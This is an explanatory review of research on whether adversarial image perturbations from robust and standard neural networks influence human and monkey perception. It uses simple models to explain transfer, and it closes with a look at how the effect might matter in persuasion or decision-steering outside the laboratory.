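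Networks trained against L∞ attacks produced perturbations that steered people significantly less than those from networks trained against L2 attacks.

The steering also worked on pictures unlike those the networks had learned from:

| Starting picture | Chose the target class |
|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs of the nine classes | 60% |
| Photographs of the same classes from other sources | 51% |
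| Arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media | 55% |
| Random noise | 70% |

Gaziv and colleagues also perturbed pictures towards nine new animal classes that the network had no output for. For each animal, they averaged the network's internal representations of 60 pictures, then changed the starting picture to bring its representation closer to that average. People again tended to choose the intended animal, though less often than in the main experiment.

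People were still less sensitive than networks. The fairest comparison is with a sister network, which has the same design and training as the attacked network but a different random start, because the attack used no gradients from either the sister network or the person. People needed a perturbation about twice as large as the sister network did to be disrupted equally often. The gap is much larger for standard networks, whose perturbations easily fool a sister network but hardly affect people.

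A natural explanation is that adversarial training repeatedly exposes the network to perturbations that reverse fragile patterns, so it learns to rely on patterns that are harder to reverse. An attacker then has to change those patterns, many of which people apparently use too. Awad and colleagues' account of why robust networks produce transferable perturbations leads to the same prediction.

### Why did the standard network have no effect?

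Asking people to name a picture is a much less sensitive test than giving them a paired choice, because the visible object usually determines the name they give. A simple model of decision-making shows how large the difference can be.

Suppose that a person's impression of how cat-like a picture is varies from one look to the next, with a standard deviation of 1, and that a perturbation raises the average impression by s. In a paired choice, the person compares the impressions from two versions of one picture, so

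P(choose the cat version) = Φ( s / √2 )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a bell-shaped random value falls less than z standard deviations above its average. To call a dog a cat, however, the person's impression of a cat has to exceed the impression of a dog, which starts with a lead of D:

P(answer "cat") = Φ( (s − D) / √2 )

Veerabadran and colleagues found 52% at 2 levels, which corresponds to an s of about 0.07. If the dog's lead is 4, a shift of that size raises the rate of "cat" answers from 0.23% to 0.27%, or four extra answers per 10,000 trials. Even a perturbation strong enough to produce 60% in a paired choice would raise the rate only to 0.50%. No experiment of ordinary size would detect either change.

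On the same assumptions, making people answer "cat" 60% of the time takes a shift of about 4.4, more than ten times the shift needed for 60% in a paired choice. The lead of 4 is only an illustration, and a real nine-way choice has more competitors, but the model shows why the robust network's result is striking.

Gaziv and colleagues also attacked a single network and did not randomly rotate or resize the images, which may have further weakened the standard network's effect on people. Neither group gave people a paired choice between perturbations from a standard and a robust network at the same budget, which would have measured both networks' effects on the same scale.

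### Are people making a mistake?

A sceptic could object that perturbations from robust networks do not fool people. If a perturbation adds a beak and feathers to a photograph of a dog, a person who answers "bird" is describing the picture correctly. Gaziv and colleagues count an answer as an error whenever it differs from the class of the original photograph, but that class may no longer be right for the altered photograph.

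Several of their results support this objection. People chose the target most often when the starting picture was random noise, which contained no original object to misidentify, so they must have recognised something in the perturbation itself. Changing the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds also made little difference, even though mistakes caused by haste should become rarer as people look for longer. When the researchers targeted two classes at once, such as frog and bird, the robust network often produced pictures that combined recognisable features of both.

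The perturbation budget exceeds 20, the level above which Guo and colleagues warn that a pasted-in object can change people's reports.

Gaziv and colleagues tested one simple way of adding a new object, which was to blend each photograph with a picture of the target class within the same budget. People's answers stayed at the baseline rate throughout, so a budget of 30 is not enough by itself to change their answers. But blending is a weak comparison, because two ImageNet pictures are typically about 130 apart, and a budget of 30 therefore allows only about 23% of the second picture to show faintly over the first.

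Pasting in a small object would be a tougher comparison. If the pasted pixels differ from the originals by a typical amount, the perturbation budget allows a patch of about 52 by 52 pixels, or 5% of the image. People asked for the best description of the whole image might still choose the large dog over the small crab. A robust network seems to use the budget more efficiently by turning parts of the existing object into parts of another, but measuring the difference would require a direct test.

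The objection therefore holds against the claim that people have a hidden flaw in their vision, which Gaziv and colleagues suggest when they write of "bugs" and "wormholes" between categories. It weakens the claim that networks and people share features much less. Nobody programmed the network with what people look for in a bird, yet following its gradient produced something that people called a bird. If the changes are real bird features, the network and people must both use them.

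The result also does not refute the crocodile conjecture of Wichmann and Geirhos, because the conjecture concerns changes of about 2.5 levels, far smaller than a budget of 30.

### Evidence from neurons

People's answers to a question about a picture reflect only the end of a long process. Brain recordings can show whether a perturbation also changes how the visual system represents the picture before the person answers.

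The earliest evidence reveals little about which networks work best. The brain-imaging study that Veerabadran and colleagues cite shows only that the signal reaches the brain. They also describe an experiment in which researchers trained a network to match face-selective neurons in macaque monkeys, then used it to push pictures towards a target category. The responses of both monkeys and people shifted towards that category, but the changes to the pictures were easy to see.

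Most later work concerns the inferior temporal cortex, or IT, the last stage of the brain's main pathway for recognising objects. Guo and colleagues found that units deep in robust networks were about as sensitive to small perturbations as recording sites in monkey IT. The robust networks also reliably predicted which tiny changes to a picture would have an unexpectedly large effect on those sites. This was partly why Gaziv and colleagues tested people.

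Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, tried to control IT directly. On the first day, they recorded the responses of about ten sites in a monkey's brain to more than 10,000 photographs. Overnight, they fitted a weighted sum of a robust ResNet-50's internal values to each site's responses. They then used gradients to compute perturbations for new pictures, each designed to push the sites' activity in a chosen direction, such as raising one site's activity without changing the others'. They showed the monkey the perturbed pictures the next day.

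To score the result, let Δ be the list of changes in activity, one number per site, and let u be the intended direction, scaled to length 1. With n sites,

intended effect = Δ · u

side effects = ‖ Δ − (Δ · u)u ‖ / √(n − 1)

For example, suppose only the first of three sites is the target, and the activities change by 3, 0.8 and −0.6. The intended effect is 3 and the side effects are 1/√2, or about 0.7. Changes are measured in standard deviations of a site's normal responses, so a change of 4 covers nearly its whole usual range.

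In experiments on three monkeys, the intended effect averaged 2.7, about two and a half times the side effects. One site normally produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second in response to photographs, but averaged 514 in response to the perturbed versions. The network ranked the directions well by how easy they would be to produce, but it overestimated how strong the effects would be.

The perturbations looked nearly invisible to the researchers, which makes it harder to infer what an animal sees from how its neurons respond. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues suggest that many different states of IT may correspond to the same percept, in which case a perturbation can change neurons a great deal without changing what the animal sees. They left tests of perception to future work. They also used only a robust network, so the experiment cannot show that a standard one would have done worse.

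### Robust and standard networks compared in monkeys

In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared a standard ResNet-50 with a robust one. They recorded from face-selective parts of IT and fitted both networks to each recording site. Both predicted the responses to new photographs about equally well.

The researchers then used each network to alter ten photographs in 11 steps, from a version that should suppress a site to one that should excite it strongly. If a network has captured what the site responds to, the site's activity should rise steadily along the sequence. They measured this with the correlation between intended and actual responses, averaged over five sites in each monkey:

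| Network used to alter the pictures | First monkey | Second monkey |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 0.47 | 0.31 |

The standard network still had some control over the neurons, so its features had some relevance to them. The robust network's changes emphasised connected face contours, whereas the standard network's emphasised local textures such as hair and fur. This resembles the difference Veerabadran and colleagues observed between transformers and convolutional networks.

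Prince and colleagues also made controversial stimuli, images that would excite a site according to one network and suppress it according to the other. Only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the recorded activity. The sample was small, with ten sites in two monkeys, and the researchers chose the most reliable sites, but both tests gave the same result in both animals.

A larger version of the work suggests that robust networks' advantage is not limited to one architecture. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, reported on five macaques and ten networks, including ResNets and vision transformers. Perturbations made with robust versions of both designs consistently controlled neurons as intended, with correlations above 0.8 at certain sites. Most of the networks had predicted responses to ordinary photographs about equally well.

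### Why good prediction doesn't guarantee control

In a systematic evaluation, Prince and colleagues have since found that networks that predict neurons well often fail to control them. The networks that fail tend to add very fine detail to pictures, and neurons respond less to such detail. Some of these networks can still predict which pictures made with other networks will work. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) summarises these results.

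In their explanation, researchers fit a network to a neuron by predicting the neuron's response as a weighted sum w · x, where x lists the network's features for a picture and w the fitted weights. To raise the response, an attacker changes the picture so that its features move in the direction of w. Accurate prediction therefore requires only that the weights give the right sums for natural pictures, whereas controlling the neuron requires the weights themselves to be right.

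Suppose a neuron responds to a coarse feature but not to fine detail, so its true weights on the two are (1, 0). Across ordinary photographs, the coarse feature has a standard deviation of 1 and the fine detail has a standard deviation of only 0.1. If the fitting procedure wrongly gives the weights (1, 3), its predictions on these photographs still have a correlation of about 0.96 with the neuron's true responses, because the fine detail varies so little.

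Moving the picture a distance of 1 in the direction of the fitted weights raises the prediction by √10, or about 3.2, but raises the neuron's response by only 1/√10, or about 0.3, because most of the change is in fine detail that the neuron ignores. If another network changes only the coarse feature, the faulty weights still predict the effect correctly, which explains the third finding.

Wang, Prince and colleagues developed this theory for neurons, using a much simplified linear model. It could also help explain why a standard network's perturbations have so little effect on people, though the experiments on people did not test this. The network may use some of the same features as people, but an attack on it may put most of the allowed change into fine detail that people barely respond to.

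### Brain imaging and other comparisons

Models fitted to human brain scans show a similar split between prediction and sensitivity, but so far these models have been compared only with each other. In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) fitted 14 standard networks and several robust ones to existing scans of four people who had viewed the same 1,000 photographs. They modeled brain areas that respond mainly to faces, bodies or places.

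The fitted models were almost equally accurate on new photographs. But perturbations with an L2 budget of 5, which were too small for people to notice in a pilot test, drastically changed the standard networks' predictions of brain activity. Perturbations from one standard network had little effect on another's predictions. Those from robust networks transferred better, particularly to other robust networks.

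McNeal and Ratan Murty let each perturbation grow until it had the same predicted effect. The perturbations from robust networks then changed the pictures in ways that people could interpret. Those that raised the predicted response of the face area made a picture more face-like, and those that raised the predicted response of the place area turned people into parts of the background. Standard networks needed changes so small that the pictures looked the same. The researchers did not show the altered pictures to anyone in a scanner, so the effects on the brain remain predictions.

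Other comparisons also mostly favour robust networks. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (2022) reports that robust networks better predict the responses of neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* (2024) tested a large set of networks and several measures of how well they perform on unfamiliar images. Adversarial robustness was the only measure that predicted how closely a network matched neurons' responses to naturalistic images.

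The advantage of robust networks may extend to hearing. Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2026), in *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy*, synthesised sounds for which a standard and a robust network predicted different brain responses, then played them to people in a scanner. The robust network predicted the responses substantially better in every auditory region tested. This difference did not appear with natural sounds.

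A network can match the brain better than other networks do and still match it poorly. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* compares standard networks, robust networks and networks trained on much larger datasets with brain recordings from two macaques, using 3,200 pictures in eight classes. The two monkeys' brains were highly consistent with each other from picture to picture, but the networks diverged from both.

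## Why can an unseen network predict people better than the network that was attacked?

An attack exploits whatever the attacked network is most sensitive to, and much of that sensitivity is peculiar to that network. An unseen network doesn't have the same peculiarities, so it responds mainly to the part of the perturbation that also affects other systems, possibly including people. Its response may therefore better predict which images will sway people, even though the attacked network responds far more strongly.

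Nobody has tested this directly with small perturbations. Veerabadran and colleagues found a weak image-by-image correlation between human bias and network bias, but report it only for an unseen network. The evidence for the explanation comes from other kinds of images, and a simple model helps connect that evidence to perturbations.

### A shared part and a part of its own

The numbers in this model are illustrative. Suppose the gradient of a network's score for the target class has two parts:

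g = c + u

Every network has the same c but its own u. We assume that the u vectors are perpendicular to c and to one another. We also assume that, under random perturbations, the effect of c has a variance of 1 and the effect of u has a variance of 9. The squared lengths of c and u are in the same ratio, so we can set them to 1 and 9.

An attacker who averages the scores of k networks follows the average gradient:

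ḡ = c + (u₁ + … + u_k) / k

Averaging leaves the shared part unchanged. The networks' own parts point in unrelated directions, so the squared length of their sum is 9k. Dividing the sum by k divides its squared length by k², which leaves 9/k.

Within an L2 budget of ε, the best perturbation is δ = ε · ḡ/‖ḡ‖. It raises the average score of the attacked networks by

ḡ · δ = ε · (1 + 9/k) / √(1 + 9/k)

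In the numerator, the 1 comes from the shared part and the 9/k from the own parts, so

shared fraction of the effect = 1 / (1 + 9/k) = k / (k + 9)

An unseen network has an own part too, but the perturbation contains nothing that lines up with it. Only c contributes, and the unseen network's score rises by ε/√(1 + 9/k). With ε set to 1, the model gives:

| Networks attacked | Shared fraction of the effect | Rise in the attacked networks' average score | Rise in an unseen network's score |
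|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 40% | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 53% | 1.38 | 0.73 |
| 270 | 97% | 1.02 | 0.98 |

Attacking six networks instead of one halves the effect on the attacked networks and doubles the effect on an unseen network. The experiments on people used ensembles of ten networks in 2018 and six in 2023.

The model may also explain why attacking a single robust network can influence people so strongly. If adversarial training cut the variance of the network's own part from 9 to 1, an attack on that network alone would have a shared fraction of 50%.

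### Why the attacked network is a poor guide

To predict which images will sway people, a network's response has to rise and fall from image to image as people's does. Suppose people respond to the shared part, only more weakly, and an attacker perturbs two images using one network:

| Image | Squared length of shared part | Squared length of own part | Rise in the attacked network | Rise in an unseen network |
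|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 9 | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 2.83 | 0.71 |

The attacked network responds more to the first image, because the part of the perturbation specific to that network is larger there. The unseen network responds more to the second image, as people would.

If the attacker used six such networks, their average score would also rise more for the second image (1.73 versus 1.58). The unseen network's advantage should therefore be largest when the attacker uses only one network, and it could be small with large ensembles.

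A strong attack also makes the attacked network's output nearly the same for every image. If the attack raises the log odds of the target to 8 on one image and 12 on another, the network gives the target a probability above 99.9% both times. In a paired choice it would pick the predicted version every time, and a measure that has the same value for every image can't correlate with anything. The raw scores would still differ between images, but mostly because of the part specific to that network.

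The model's assumptions are too simple for real networks. When networks learn from the same photographs, their own parts probably overlap somewhat. They may also share cues that people ignore, and averaging over networks would keep those cues along with the ones people use.

### Averaging away the own part

If averaging perturbations from many networks removes what is peculiar to each one, the remaining pattern should be easier for people and other networks to recognize. Menn, Feng and colleagues tried this with 270 networks in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023). They gave each network ten slightly noisy copies of a photograph, computed an untargeted perturbation for each copy, and averaged all 2,700.

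People then saw only the averaged pattern, with its contrast stretched, and chose one of 20 labels. They chose the class of the original photograph 80.7% of the time, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. Many patterns looked like faint negatives of the object, such as the outline of a shark. Adding that negative to the photograph lowers the contrast of the features that identify the shark.

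The researchers tested single-network and averaged perturbations on VGG-16, a network outside the 270, but did not show people the single-network ones. VGG-16 correctly classified about 5% of the single-network perturbations, no better than chance, and between 38% and 56% of the averaged ones, depending on the attack.

The averaged patterns also caused more errors. With every pixel value changed by about 5 levels, they cut the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 13.2%. Patterns computed from a single ResNet-50 cut it only to 63.3%, even though that ResNet-50 was one of the four.

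This fits the model well, although averaging over noisy copies also removes randomness unrelated to differences between networks. The patterns mostly weaken evidence for the correct class, so we learn less from them about why people lean towards a wrong class chosen by the attacker.

The way a network processes ordinary photographs also seems to be partly shared with other networks and partly its own. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, measured how similar 22,248 pictures of objects are to one another in each of 162 networks. They broke each network's similarities down into 50 dimensions, such as one that groups pictures of food, and scored each dimension by how consistently it reappeared in the other networks.

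People then looked at the pictures that scored highest on each of about a thousand of these dimensions. They found no common theme in 78% of the least widely shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most widely shared. Networks with more widely shared dimensions were also better at predicting human similarity judgements and activity in monkey IT.

Dimensions peculiar to one network, its own part, contributed as much to its similarity structure as the shared dimensions did. But these results measure similarity between photographs, not sensitivity to small pixel changes, so they can't show whether the variances of 1 and 9 are realistic.

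### Images that a network treats as equivalent

A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activity in a chosen layer of a network as a natural image, although its pixels may be quite different. The name comes from research on human vision, where metamers are physically different stimuli that look identical, such as two mixtures of light that appear the same colour. Metamers show which changes a network ignores, unlike adversarial perturbations, which exploit changes it is too sensitive to.

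In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started each metamer from random noise. They kept the network's weights fixed and followed the gradient to change the pixels until the chosen layer responded almost as it did to the natural image. Later layers then also matched, so the network gave both images the same label.

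People sorted each metamer into one of 16 categories. Metamers made from early layers resembled the original picture and were easy to recognise. Metamers made from the last layers of standard networks often looked like noise, and people did little better than guessing. Adversarial training made late-layer metamers more recognisable, though still less so than natural images. Training with random perturbations of the same size didn't help.

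The researchers then gave each network's metamers to other networks. These networks also failed to recognise most late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 layers of the visual networks, how often other networks recognised a layer's metamers correlated strongly with how often people did. The same pattern held for networks that recognise spoken words.

The network that produced a metamer can't predict whether people will recognise it, because it recognises nearly all of its own metamers by construction, including those that look like noise to people and other networks. Other networks are informative because they lack that network's peculiar blind spots, as the model would suggest.

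However, each point in the correlation is the average for a whole layer, and both people and networks tend to recognise metamers from later layers less well. Layer depth could therefore produce much of the correlation. To match the question about individual perturbed images, researchers would need to check whether other networks predict which metamers people recognise among those from the same layer.

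Optimising a metamer on several networks should reduce what is peculiar to each. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) did this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* by switching to a different network every ten steps. Ensembles of convolutional networks produced late-layer metamers that networks outside the ensemble could often recognise, with an average accuracy of about 42%, compared with less than 20% in most of the researchers' earlier experiments.

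Ensembles of standard transformers did not produce recognisable late-layer metamers. Robust transformers produced natural-looking metamers that other networks often failed to classify. Averaging across transformers may keep whatever they all have in common, even if convolutional networks lack it. Lukas and colleagues measured recognition only with networks, so their results don't show whether ensemble metamers are easier for people to recognise.

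### Making two networks disagree

A controversial stimulus is an image optimised so that two networks confidently give different answers. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) introduced the method to find out which networks best predict human judgement. Accurate networks mostly agree with one another and with people on ordinary photographs, so it is hard to tell the networks apart using those images.

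Suppose network A should see a 3 and network B a 7. The score for an image is the smallest of four numbers:

min { p_A(3), 1 − p_A(7), p_B(7), 1 − p_B(3) }

If A gives 0.9 for a 3 and 0.05 for a 7, while B gives 0.8 for a 7 and 0.1 for a 3, the score is 0.8. The researchers started from random noise, followed the gradient to raise the score, and accepted images that scored at least 0.75.

When network A classifies an image as a 3 and network B classifies it as a different digit, at least one of them must be wrong. Network B is wrong if a person sees a 3, and both networks are wrong if the person sees neither digit. The experimenter doesn't need to decide in advance what the image shows. In an ordinary adversarial attack, the experimenter has to assume that the perturbation leaves the correct answer unchanged.

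Golan and colleagues tested nine classifiers of handwritten digits against the judgements of 30 people, and seven classifiers of small colour photographs against those of 60. When both classifiers in a pair were standard networks, the images usually looked meaningless to people. The best predictors of human judgement were classifiers that also learn what images of each class look like, instead of learning only to tell the classes apart. On the photographs, robust networks were the second-best predictors.

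No classifier predicted one person's ratings as well as the average of the other people's ratings did, which was the noise ceiling in this experiment. Falling short of the ceiling is common with controversial stimuli. In *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, an interview with Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, Kriegeskorte says that "we usually find that all our current models are wrong".

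In the shared-plus-own model, this search isolates the own parts better than an ordinary attack does. To raise the score for "3 rather than 7" in one network and lower it in the other, an attacker follows the difference between their gradients:

g₁ − g₂ = (c + u₁) − (c + u₂) = u₁ − u₂

The shared part cancels out, so it should not systematically push people or uninvolved networks either way. They should respond to whatever shared cues the image happens to contain, and should agree with one another more often than with either of the two targeted networks.

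### Four robust networks and sixty people

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that can test this prediction. They attacked two convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L), all trained to be robust with a perturbation budget of 4 levels.

To avoid meaningless images, the researchers searched among pictures from BigGAN, a network that generates images of ImageNet classes. They used 128 numbers to set each picture's details and two more to set the mixture of the two target classes. An evolutionary algorithm tried 22 sets of these numbers at a time, favoured the sets whose pictures made the two classifiers disagree most confidently, and repeated this for up to 500 rounds. It needed only the classifiers' probabilities, not their gradients.

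Four networks form six pairs, and eight classes, such as lion and race car, allow 56 ways to give the two networks in a pair different targets. The researchers kept three images for each combination of pair and targets, for a total of 1,008 images (6 × 56 × 3). The 60 participants each judged 168 images, so every image received ten judgements. Participants chose between the two target labels without a time limit and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

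To estimate the noise ceiling, the researchers predicted each person's answer from the majority of the nine others who saw the same image. These predictions were right 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, depending on which network the images targeted.

| Who is compared | How often they agree |
|---|---|
| A person and a network, on images aimed at that network | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| A person and the same four networks, on images aimed at the others | 64.6% to 72.0% |
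| A person and one of 17 uninvolved robust networks (average) | 67.3% |
| Two of the 17 uninvolved networks (average) | 67.2% |
| Two people (average) | 81.3% |

Guessing would give 50%. The results match the prediction, since networks agreed with people only when nobody had optimised the images against them.

Ambiguous pictures don't explain the chance-level agreement. Even when all ten people gave the same answer, the targeted networks matched it only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When people were certain of their answers, the networks matched them 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, while the majority answer among the other people matched them more than 92% of the time.

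Taking confidence into account changes the result slightly. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship, the targeted convolutional networks scored 0.10 and 0.15, both reliably above zero. The two transformers' scores were not reliably above zero. Some agreement therefore remained between people and the targeted convolutional networks.

### Did the design force the result?

Reznik and colleagues used a simulation to check whether a targeted network could have scored above chance. For each network, they simulated 60 people whose choices followed its preferences, with enough randomness to match the real noise ceiling. Each network agreed with its simulated people on 85.5% to 87.9% of the images aimed at it, so a network that shared people's category boundaries would have scored well above chance.

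The simulation shows that any one network's agreement with people could have differed from chance, but the average across all four was fixed. The two targeted networks give opposite answers to every image, so each human answer matches exactly one of them. The four scores must therefore average 50%, as the reported scores do. If one network had reached 86%, the other three would have averaged about 38%.

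The 50% average therefore doesn't measure how unlike people these networks are in general. The experiment could have shown one network consistently agreeing with people, but it didn't. The design didn't force the uninvolved networks to score above 50%, so their scores are the better evidence for a shared part.

This result is compatible with the experiments by Gaziv and colleagues, in which perturbations made with robust networks strongly affected people. Following one robust network's gradient changes the features it shares with people as well as those only it uses, whereas changing an image to make two robust networks disagree tends to cancel the features they share. Adversarial training also constrains a network's answers only for images close to its training photographs, and these generated images could be much further away. Among the 17 uninvolved networks, the more robust ones did not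 agree with people significantly more often.

### Do networks share something that people lack?

The uninvolved networks agreed with people much less often than people agreed with one another, even though the images weren't designed to target either group. One possible reason is that much of what each network responds to is specific to that network. Another is that the networks share cues that people don't use.

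The agreement rates allow a rough check. Doubling a rate and subtracting 1 gives a scale on which guessing is 0 and perfect agreement is 1. Two people then score 0.626, and a person and a network 0.346. Suppose everyone follows a single common signal with some independent error, and that all images are equally clear. The score for any two observers is then the product of how closely each follows the signal:

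- person: √0.626 ≈ 0.79
- network: 0.346 / 0.79 ≈ 0.44
- two networks: 0.44 × 0.44 ≈ 0.19, or about 60% agreement

The actual rate for two networks was 67.2%, so they have more in common than this simple account implies. They may rely on some of the same cues that people ignore, as they seemed to with the fooling images that nine out of ten networks labelled alike. Some images may also be easy for every network and others hard, which would raise their agreement too. Several of the 17 networks also have closely related designs.

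If the networks do share cues that people don't use, an unseen network's response to a perturbation reflects both those cues and the ones it shares with people. Attacking a larger ensemble would strengthen the influence of both. This could be one reason perturbations that transfer almost perfectly between networks still shift people's responses by only a few percentage points.

### Applying this to small perturbations

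None of these experiments used the small perturbations of the paired-choice studies. Menn and colleagues showed people the perturbation without the photograph. Metamers and controversial stimuli can differ from any photograph by far more than 2 or even 16 levels. The linear model applies only to small changes, so at best it explains the controversial stimuli by analogy.

Researchers could test the idea on the images from 2023 by measuring the six attacked networks' bias on each image and comparing it with human bias. A cleaner design would use six networks, leave a different one out of the attack each time, and compare its bias with that of the other five. Each network would be attacked in five rounds and unseen in one, so differences in quality between networks could not explain the result. The analysis would need to compare images with the same budget and target, because pooling images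 that differ in either can produce a correlation by itself.

Like a network, a person may have weaknesses that others don't share. To attack one person's visual system as directly as a network, an experimenter would need that person's gradients or an enormous number of their answers. Reznik and colleagues therefore leave open whether individuals have such weaknesses. People's 81.3% agreement comes from images that nobody had optimised against any of them, so the fair comparison is with the 67.3% of the uninvolved networks, not the 50% of the targeted ones.

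Feather and colleagues raise the same possibility for metamers, but doubt that large individual blind spots are inevitable. Adversarial training and some design changes made metamers easier for other networks to recognise. A system can therefore recognise objects with fewer peculiarities than standard networks have, but this doesn't tell us how many a human brain has.

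## Could the effect matter outside the laboratory?

The effect of small perturbations on people is too weak, and too closely tied to an artificial task, to be much of a practical threat today. It could become one if it extends to judgements people care about, because software can design perturbations to favour a chosen response and apply them to any number of pictures. No published experiment appears to have tested whether the effect extends to such judgements when the perturbations are as small as those in the paired-choice experiments.

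In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues raised the concern that someone might alter a photograph of a politician to make the politician seem unusually trustworthy or untrustworthy to voters. Veerabadran and colleagues add that an effect too weak to matter for any one person can still be reliable across a population. They compare it to priming, in which something people have seen or heard influences them later without their knowing the cause. They think perturbations differ from priming because viewers may mistake them for noise and attackers can compute them automatically for a specific purpose. The comparison doesn't add much support, since several well-known priming findings have failed to replicate.

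They think how worried we should be depends on whether perturbations can change impressions such as trustworthiness, but they tested only categories of physical objects.

### What two percentage points amount to

With perturbations of 2 levels, people chose the predicted version 52% of the time, which is 20 more choices in every 1,000 than an even split. If there are only two options, the gap between them grows by 40, because every choice one option gains comes from the other.

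An effect this small is hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of telling 52% from 50%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a researcher needs about

n = [ (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.52 × 0.48)) / 0.02 ]² ≈ 4,900 choices

Outside the laboratory, a researcher can't assume that the split would be exactly even without the perturbation, so they would have to compare people who saw the perturbed picture with people who saw the original. That takes about 9,800 people in each group. A large website could run the test in an afternoon, but an outsider who suspected manipulation would struggle to do so.

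With a million choices, the expected shift is 20,000, while chance typically moves the total by only about 500, so a weak effect can be reliable across a population. The share of people affected stays at 2%, however many people see the picture.

Even that 2% assumes that people have no preference to begin with. In the simple model of decision-making used earlier for naming tasks, the same shift does less when most people already prefer something else:

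| Share who would choose the target anyway | Extra choices per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20 |
| 25% | 16 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 1.4 |

Suppose a million voters see a perturbed photograph, 50,000 of them are undecided, and the rest won't change their minds. If the full effect carried over from "cat-like" judgments to voting, it would move 1,000 votes. That could decide a very close election, but it is extremely generous to assume that the full effect would carry over.

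### What the experiments leave out

The paired-choice experiments let people compare two versions of one picture. On a website or a poster, a person sees only one version and may compare it only with different pictures, or with none. Differences between those pictures make a faint signal much easier to miss. The participants also had nothing at stake when they chose, for example, which omelette picture looked more like a cat, and they answered while looking at the pictures. We don't know whether any influence remains a minute later, or whether the effects of seeing many perturbed pictures add up.

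Later studies have tested some of these missing elements, but with larger changes to the pictures. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep and colleagues (2026) studied more realistic choices between products, houses, hotels and job candidates. They had an image generator edit each picture repeatedly and kept the edits that a vision-language model preferred, without using any human responses. They then tested the pictures on 154 people, who chose the originals about 30% of the time and the final versions 62% to 68% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference.

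These edits are easy to see. The generator put job candidates in business clothes and made houses look as if they had been photographed at twilight, with better landscaping. Cherep and colleagues say explicitly that the edits are not adversarial perturbations. Much of the effect came from the first edit, before any optimisation, when the generator was told only to make the picture more appealing. With one of the three methods, for example, people chose the original images 29% of the time, the images after the first edit 59% of the time, and the final images 66% of the time. The rise from 59% to 66% was not statistically significant.

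Gebhardt, Willardt and colleagues (2025), in *Regressor-Guided Image Editing Shifts Emotion and Disengagement Timing in Social Media*, tested the effect on people's feelings and under conditions closer to ordinary viewing. They trained a network on 20,460 pictures that people had rated for pleasantness and emotional intensity, then used it to make pictures less emotionally stirring. In a study with 56 people, edits to the content, such as clothing, facial features and apparent age, shifted emotion without making the pictures look worse, but adjustments to colour, contrast or style did not.

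They then put the content edits into a social media feed and tested it on 188 people. Contrary to their preregistered hypotheses, people's total time in the feed did not differ between the edited and original pictures. An exploratory analysis suggested that people who left the feed did so earlier when the pictures were edited, but turning the pictures grey had a similar effect. So even visible edits made with a network trained on human feelings did not clearly change this everyday behaviour.

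The closest test for trustworthiness is *Subjective Face Transform using Human First Impressions* (2023), which describes a system for making faces look more or less trustworthy, dominant or attractive. The researchers asked 54 people to compare the results. But the system learned from people's first impressions and visibly changed the faces, so the study doesn't show whether a faint perturbation computed without such data would affect trust.

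### Steering people with a model of their choices

An attacker who has data on human behaviour can do much more. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, steered people through simple games in three steps:

1. They trained a recurrent network, which keeps a running memory of past events, to predict people's next move from their earlier moves and rewards.
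2. They trained a second network, the adversary, to steer the first one towards a chosen behaviour. This took far more practice games than they could have run with people.
3. They let the adversary control the game for new players.

In one game, players repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiley face, worth one cent, when they picked a rewarded one. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over 100 rounds, but it could decide when. The researchers trained the first network on data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, who chose the target square 70% of the time. The adversary mainly put rewards on the other square when the player was unlikely to choose it, so those rewards went unnoticed.

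In a second game, players had to press a key for most shapes but not for a rare one. The adversary rearranged when the rare shapes appeared, which raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 in 350 rounds. In a third game, players decided how much money to entrust to a partner. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first and then kept more and more. Another adversary, trained to make the outcome fair, reduced the gap between the two players' earnings.

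These effects are far larger than 2 points, but they involve a different kind of influence, because the adversary controlled what players experienced over many rounds and, in the first and third games, adapted to each player's moves. The players did not necessarily misperceive anything. Someone who keeps finding rewards on one square has good reason to return to it, and in simulations the adversary steered a standard learning algorithm to the target about 73% of the time.

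In one simulation, Dezfouli and colleagues took an adversary trained against that learning algorithm and tested it on the network that imitated people. It got the target choice 58.1% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the adversary trained on human data, so its margin above chance was less than a third as large. This is the closest the study comes to a perturbation that transfers without human data.

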